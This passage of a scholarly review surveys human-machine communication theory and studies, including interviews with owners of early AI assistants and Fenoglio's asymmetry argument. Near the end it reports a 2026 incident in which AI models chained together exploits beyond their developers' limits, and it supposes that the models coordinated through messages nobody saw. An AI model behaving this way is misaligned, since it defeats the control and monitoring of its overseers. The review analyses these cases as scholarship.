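Sundar and Lee kept more of the discipline's existing categories. Their 2022 article, *Rethinking Communication in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, combines two distinctions, communicator versus mediator and mass versus interpersonal communication. Guerrero-Solé's *IMAGINE* (2022) sets out the four resulting roles in a table much like this one.

| | Mass communication | Interpersonal communication |
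|---|---|---|
| **Communicator** | Creator, such as a virtual influencer or news-writing program | Converser, such as a chatbot or smart speaker |
| **Mediator** | Curator, such as a recommender system | Co-author, such as automatic correction or suggested replies |

Ruth's chatbot therefore starts as a converser and becomes a co-author when it drafts her message. Unlike AI-MC, the scheme also covers the ranking of social media feeds.

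A news app that puts the earnings story at the top of a reader's screen shows how the three approaches differ. Sundar and Lee would call the ranking software a curator, and therefore a mediator. Guzman and Lewis would probably not count it as communicative AI, because its designers did not intend it as a communicator. Banks and de Graaf could treat it as a receiver of the reader's clicks and a sender of the ranked list. They could all agree on what the software does, so they disagree mostly about which exchanges count as communication.

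Guerrero-Solé objects that the four roles leave out AI that measures how a message affects its audience. Guerrero-Solé proposes adding one program to monitor people's reactions and another to compare them with the communicator's goals, so that the reactions determine what the creator produces next. Much of this was hypothetical in 2022. It relied on brain scans and on reading emotions from faces, which Guerrero-Solé acknowledges is controversial.

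The South China Morning Post, one of Lewis and Simon's examples, already had a simpler version, which used machine learning to sort readers into groups as a basis for customized offerings. Software that analyzes the audience does not fit easily into any of the four roles, even without brain scans.

Sundar has since described another difficulty, which is that one AI agent can take on several roles. Jang and Sundar imagine a company that asks an agent to handle the publicity for a product launch. The agent is a converser when it asks a manager about the schedule, a curator when it monitors coverage of competitors, a co-author when it drafts pitches for the manager to send to journalists, and a creator when it publishes press releases.

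Because the agent decides how to proceed, even an attentive user may struggle to tell whether it is the source of a message or a channel for the company. Jang and Sundar suggest that such systems label each step with the role involved. This suggestion seems sensible, though they have not tested it. It implies that the four roles describe tasks better than they describe whole systems.

### The size and shape of the field

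In *Human-Machine Communication Scholarship Trends*, Richards, Spence and Edwards (2022) examined 28 communication journals from 2011 to 2021 and classified 132 of 9,497 articles, or 1.39 percent, as HMC. The annual number of HMC articles rose from 12 in 2019 to 26 in 2020 and 57 in 2021.

The field's own journal, founded in 2020, published 25 of the articles from those last two years. The other 58 are still more than twice the 26 published in 2018 and 2019, so the new journal does not explain all of the growth. Special issues also contributed, publishing about a fifth of the 132 articles.

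The count depends on a broad definition of HMC. The largest group, 34 articles, dealt with virtual or augmented reality, ahead of robots (25), virtual agents (21) and AI (18). One of the definitions that Richards and colleagues used includes "technologically augmented persons," but a headset is often closer to a channel than to a communicator. Without those 34, HMC made up about 1 percent of the articles.

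Heidi Makady and Fanjue Liu, then doctoral students at the University of Florida, found far more studies. They examined 444, published from 2010 to 2021 in leading journals on communication and media technologies, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Societal Issues and User Experience and Engagement Dominated Human-Machine Communication Research* (2022). The choice of journals probably explains much of the gap. Richards and colleagues, for example, left out *Computers in Human Behavior* because it does not focus directly on communication, although they knew it published HMC research.

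Makady and Liu found two broad interests. Some studies dealt with concerns such as privacy and moral violations. Those about a particular technology, such as robots or smart speakers, more often examined users' experience and engagement, or the technology's persuasiveness. A newer review covers 2000 to 2024. *New study reviews 25 years of research to map the intellectual trajectory* (2026), a notice from the same college, reports that this review found nine clusters of research and a gradual shift away from work focused on robots.

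Governments and universities provided most of the funding for the studies in Makady and Liu's review, with a limited share from industry. Companies could still affect the research through their products. Richards and colleagues chose the period they studied partly because it included the arrival of tools that researchers used, such as Amazon's Alexa, SoftBank's Pepper robot and the Oculus headset.

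In Richards and colleagues' sample, 53 of the 132 articles were experiments, and three quarters of those took place in a laboratory. Another 47 developed theory or reviewed earlier work and reported no measurements. Only 16 used purely qualitative methods, as Guzman had. Richards and colleagues did not code for duration, but they had the impression that the experiments measured immediate effects rather than change over time.

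These methods help explain why Lewis and Simon found HMC better at studying single encounters than larger structures. A laboratory experiment can show how people respond to Alexa in one session, but not how Amazon decides what Alexa will say or what happens to a newspaper that comes to depend on Alexa to reach its readers.

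## 2023 to 2026: the agenda applied to generative AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, researchers had much more communicative AI to study than the voice assistants and news-writing programs of 2019. Many of them drew on Guzman and Lewis's agenda. Lewis's undated University of Oregon faculty profile, which lists publications from 2025, gives the 2020 article's citation count as "nearly 1,000."

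That total includes very different uses of the article. *Types methods and evaluations of artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of research on AI in public communication, cites it for the passing remark that AI applications often touch on communication. The reviewers also found that studies in their area often did not define AI, so the agenda's careful definition of communicative AI had probably not reached everyone who might have used it. By contrast, Joy and colleagues build an interview study on the agenda's three aspects, and Gvoždiak organizes a long theoretical argument around them.

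Guzman and Lewis have themselves turned to studying industries and institutions. Guzman lists a 2024 article with Lewis on the collective consequences of generative AI for advertising, journalism and public relations, and a 2025 institutional analysis, written with two colleagues, of the challenge generative AI poses to journalism. Lewis has also studied journalists' tweets from before and after ChatGPT's launch. He is writing a book with Rodrigo Zamith and Tomás Dodds on AI and news that emphasizes power, norms, ethics and democracy.

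Research on these subjects partly addresses the criticism that HMC focuses too narrowly on single encounters. Suppose a press officer uses a chatbot to draft an announcement, and a reporter uses another to summarize it. Someone who studied only the reporter would not notice that a chatbot had also drafted the announcement.

### Nine early adopters

Joy and colleagues limited their study to single encounters. Between mid- and late 2024, they interviewed nine men, from their late twenties to their late fifties, who had bought AI assistants marketed as able to act on their behalf. Seven owned a Rabbit R1, a pocket-sized device with a push-to-talk button. Its maker advertised a "Large Action Model" that would learn to operate the owner's apps. Two had bought the Humane AI Pin, a wearable that projected its display onto the palm. Two subscribed to Ohai, which manages calendars, and one to Docus,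 which gives medical guidance.

*Functional uncertainty* is uncertainty about what an assistant can reliably do, and these men had a lot of it. One had expected the Rabbit to order him a pizza based on his past orders, and was looking forward to a class-action lawsuit. Another concluded that the technology behind the promised learning "doesn't even exist." A third asked for any music except the Beatles, and the device played the Beatles. He had expected the marketing to exaggerate and was not fully disappointed.

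*Relational uncertainty* concerns how to address the assistant and what kind of exchange it can sustain. The Pin's owner thought it looked professional but could not find a reliable way to give it commands. Another man liked the Rabbit because he could use it while driving by pressing one button, whereas Siri kept requiring Face ID. Joy and colleagues infer that this uncertainty depends on how well a device fits an activity, not just on the device.

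*Metaphysical uncertainty* is about whether the assistant is a tool, a companion or something in between, and what it should remember. One participant dictated his reflections to the Rabbit on daily walks. The device kept a transcript, but what he said on one walk did not affect its responses on the next. The Docus subscriber imagined an assistant that would notice he had not spoken to his uncle in Cuba for a week.

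These last complaints are probably not metaphysical in the agenda's sense. The man on his walks could have been sure that the Rabbit was a machine and still have wanted it to have a better memory. Joy and colleagues reasonably argue that a device without memory cannot hold a stable role as a companion, but roles belong to the relational aspect.

The most satisfied participants had given up on a single assistant that did everything. An emergency-room nurse with ADHD recorded his meetings with patients on the Rabbit, uploaded the recordings to ChatGPT and had it draft his charts. He said he could now do 12 patients in an hour. Neither company had advertised this use, and it took some technical skill to set up. (The patients were part of this exchange too, but Joy and colleagues discuss privacy from the device owner's side.)

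Keeping to a narrow task did not always help. Docus could discuss possible diagnoses, but it refused to answer questions about drug interactions and referred its subscriber back to the doctor he had hoped to avoid consulting.

The sample is small and all male. It also excludes anyone who had returned every device and canceled every subscription, so the failures may have been worse than these interviews suggest. The devices predate today's agents, which can carry out long tasks across several programs. The Rabbit's limitations in 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, but the questions its owners faced will probably stay relevant for longer, since someone with a far more capable agent still has to find out what it can do, how to instruct it and what to tell it.

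### Commands and small talk

Joy and colleagues interpret their interviews using Xu and Li's 2024 study of voice assistants. Xu and Li surveyed 354 users in two waves and distinguished functional use, such as giving commands and looking things up, from relational use, such as making small talk or confiding in the assistant. Functional use reduced later relational use, because people who gave commands disclosed less about themselves. Relational use led to more relational use over time.

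Joy and colleagues suggest that people can make this choice at the start. One Ohai subscriber, asked whether he wanted it to feel more like a companion, answered, "Organizing, organizing, organizing." From such cases they conclude that researchers should see the agenda's dimensions as competing rather than parallel.

This conclusion relies on two meanings of "functional." Xu and Li meant a type of use, while Guzman and Lewis meant the ways people make sense of AI as a communicator, whether as a calendar or a confidant. A person who only gives an assistant orders still has a relationship with it. Commands may therefore replace small talk without one aspect of the agenda displacing another.

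The trade-off may not carry over to chatbots either. Setting a timer reveals nothing personal, but Ruth, in the earlier example, had to describe the quarrel to get advice about her brother, so her functional use of the chatbot already involved confiding in it. If commands reduce relational use by reducing disclosure, there is little reason to expect requests for advice to do the same. Xu and Li's result is best read as a finding about assistants that mostly took short commands.

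### Gvoždiak against substitution

Much research on language models compares them with people. Researchers give both the same multiple-choice questions, for example about what a speaker is hinting at, and see how close the model comes to the human score. Gvoždiak objects to this approach, which he calls *substitutionalism*, because the model takes a person's place and the people serve only as a benchmark.

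He finds the same habit in researchers who treat results from one model as results about AI in general. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for instance, illustrated their case against machine understanding with output from GPT-2, and Gvoždiak says that later models do not support the conclusion to the same extent. He also finds it in researchers who test models in English and draw conclusions about language in general.

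When researchers substitute models for people, they end up studying the machine, even though their theories come from human conversation. Few ask how people change the way they speak or interpret when they deal with a model. Gvoždiak uses the agenda's relational aspect to argue that researchers should study these people as active partners in the exchange. He cites one study that comes close, in which Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined YouTube videos from 2023 onward and found a significant increase in expressions characteristic of ChatGPT. The increase suggests that people are picking up the model's vocabulary, though some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write.

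The comparison also assumes that either the person or the model produces the message and the other receives it. Ruth's message to Tom does not fit, because the chatbot drafted it from her account and she edited it before sending it. Gvoždiak calls such a sequence a communicative micro-loop. A test that scores only the model's draft would not measure her edits.

Gvoždiak would also change the theory behind many of the tests. Researchers often start from the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained hints by assuming that speakers cooperate rationally. Gvoždiak doubts that this assumption suits a system trained to produce probable words. He prefers the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener combines the probability that the speaker would choose these words for a given meaning with the probability of that meaning beforehand.

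P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose Tom answers Ruth's message with "Fine." Beforehand, she thought there was a 60 percent chance he had calmed down and a 40 percent chance he was still annoyed. She thinks a calm Tom would send that reply one time in ten, and an annoyed Tom four times in ten. Multiplying gives 0.06 for calm and 0.16 for annoyed, so she should now be about 73 percent confident that he is annoyed (0.16 divided by 0.22).

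The framework handles degrees of confidence well, but it may still hold AI to a human standard, because it too describes speakers who rationally choose words to suit a listener. Probability also plays a different part in the two cases, since Ruth estimates what Tom meant and a language model estimates the next word.

### Context frustration

Gvoždiak's other main proposal starts from two meanings of "context." To engineers, context is the text a model can process at once, together with its training data. In the study of language use, it is the situation in which someone speaks and the assumptions that speaker and listener share. Developers have greatly increased the amount of text available to models, but Gvoždiak argues that this does not produce shared assumptions. Two people who misunderstand each other usually work toward common ground, but he thinks a person and a language model cannot,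 even in principle.

He adds the idea of context collapse from social media research, in which one post reaches friends, employers and strangers together, so the writer can no longer adjust to each. A language model serves an even more varied audience and can take on almost any role. Gvoždiak's term *context frustration* describes what users experience when they keep supplying context and the model still does not share it. Ruth could paste in ten years of messages from her brother Tom and still get poor advice, because neither of them ever needed to write down what matters most about him.

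Gvoždiak offers this as a concept and does not test it on users. The experience of the nurse in the study by Joy and colleagues gives it a little support. He said he had to explain his needs to the Rabbit so often that "now I do it with people too," and Gvoždiak had suggested that people might carry such habits into their other conversations. But a better product could fix the Rabbit's poor memory, so the nurse's experience doesn't show that common ground is impossible in principle. That claim seems stronger than Gvoždiak needs, since people never share all their assumptions either and for most purposes only have to share enough of them.

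### Act, mean and relate

Gvoždiak uses the agenda's three aspects unchanged. In *Being and becoming in human–machine communication*, Edwards and Etzrodt (2025) propose another set of three, which they call the Act–Mean–Relate paradigm. They want to explain how a machine comes to count as a communicator, whereas Guzman and Lewis listed aspects for researchers to examine.

Vladimir Ignatiev and Alena Pokhodnia (2026) reviewed all 95 articles that the journal *Human-Machine Communication* published from 2020 to 2025. They use *act* for what the machine does, *mean* for how people interpret what it does, and *relate* for how its actions develop within social relationships and shape them. The process is recursive, so a change in the relationship affects how people interpret the next action.

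In Ruth's case, the chatbot acts by writing that her brother Tom may be ashamed. Because this seems perceptive to her, she begins to treat the chatbot as a confidant and gives its opinion more weight the next evening. Edwards and Etzrodt also treat design as a third party to the exchange, so their account includes the company that decided how sympathetic the chatbot would sound.

Lewis and Simon define a communicator by its design, so the Rabbit counted as one before anyone used it. Under Act–Mean–Relate, its status depends instead on what happens between it and its owner, and a device that answers every request with the Beatles may never gain much status as a communicator. Etzrodt and Edwards (2026), in *The epistemic power of human–machine communication*, describe agency and meaning as emerging in particular situations rather than as fixed properties.

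Unlike the older definition, the proposal allows for failure, but its boundary is less clear. A car that stalls has done something, its driver may interpret the stall as spite, and the two may have a long history of problems. Few people would call this communication, but the three terms alone do not explain why not.

Ignatiev and Pokhodnia welcome the paradigm but say that its concepts need further clarification. Their own conclusions illustrate this need, since they write that machines only simulate dialogue and do not understand the messages they process, but also describe the making of meaning between people and machines as two-sided, though unequal. It is hard to say what machines contribute to meaning if they do not understand the messages.

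### The asymmetry objection

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, answers that question by arguing that the machine contributes words and people contribute everything that makes them count. Fenoglio does not discuss Guzman and Lewis, but the argument bears on their central claim.

Fenoglio first grants that people and language models do communicate. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete when a receiver understands an utterance as an utterance, whatever the sender had in mind. Elena Esposito extended this view to algorithms, whose output people can interpret and answer even though the algorithms mean nothing by it. So when Ruth reads the chatbot's reply and acts on it, communication has taken place.

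The objection comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. In Brandom's account, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others can ask for reasons, and the speaker can lose their trust. People keep track of one another's commitments in this way, and Fenoglio argues that language models have no part in the practice. Three conditions follow:

- Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness. Ruth has to judge whether Tom is really ashamed.
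- Only people are accountable. If the advice is bad, Ruth has to face Tom, and the company may have to answer for its product.
- The output has no standing until a person takes it up. A reply that nobody reads counts for nothing.

Fenoglio says that no increase in ability would change this, because what matters is a position in a social practice, which a machine can't acquire by performing better. Even if a model reported accurately on its own internal states, that would not make it answerable for its reports.

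The argument about accountability is persuasive, since the newspaper publishes the correction when an automated earnings story contains a mistake. The claim about correctness is harder to accept. Suppose the chatbot points out that Ruth's account of the quarrel contradicts what she wrote the day before. It seems to be holding her to something she said. Fenoglio can reply that the challenge has force only if Ruth accepts it as one, but Ruth could ignore a friend's challenge too. The difference is that the friend can hold it against her later, and she can hold the friend to account in return.

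Fenoglio also concedes that no behavior could count as evidence that a machine had met the standard. This is deliberate, but it means experiments can't test the claim. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. If they could, the asymmetry depends partly on how people have arranged responsibility so far, which fits poorly with Fenoglio's description of it as a structural feature of the interaction.

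HMC researchers can accept most of this and continue their work, because Lewis and Simon's definition does not attribute understanding, commitments or responsibility to machines. A researcher can agree that only people are responsible for the result and still ask why Ruth believed the chatbot, what role she gave it and how it affected her view of Tom. Fenoglio's argument even supports such research, because if everything depends on how people use a model's output, someone should study how they use it. This is close to what Gvoždiak asks for.

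The reply does mean giving up some of the agenda's more ambitious metaphysical claims, though. Guzman and Lewis wrote of "machine subjects," and Guzman defined the field as the creation of meaning "among humans and machines." If Fenoglio is right that people make meaning *from* what machines produce, these phrases overstate the machines' role. Researchers could drop them without changing any interview questions.

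Exchanges between machines are a harder case for both sides. Fenoglio discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, pursuing a narrow goal in an evaluation, chained together exploits nobody had foreseen and went beyond the limits their developers had set. Suppose several models in such a case coordinated by posting messages to one another, and no person saw the posts at the time. In Fenoglio's account, messages between systems do not count as communication until a person takes them up. The posts would then help coordinate a breach but become communication only later, when investigators read them.

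Lewis and Simon's definition also fits such posts poorly if nobody designed the models to communicate with one another. Banks and de Graaf could easily describe the posts, because they assign the roles of sender and receiver by what each participant does. Their model would not explain who should answer for the breach, but Fenoglio clearly places that responsibility on the people who set the goal, the permissions and the boundary.
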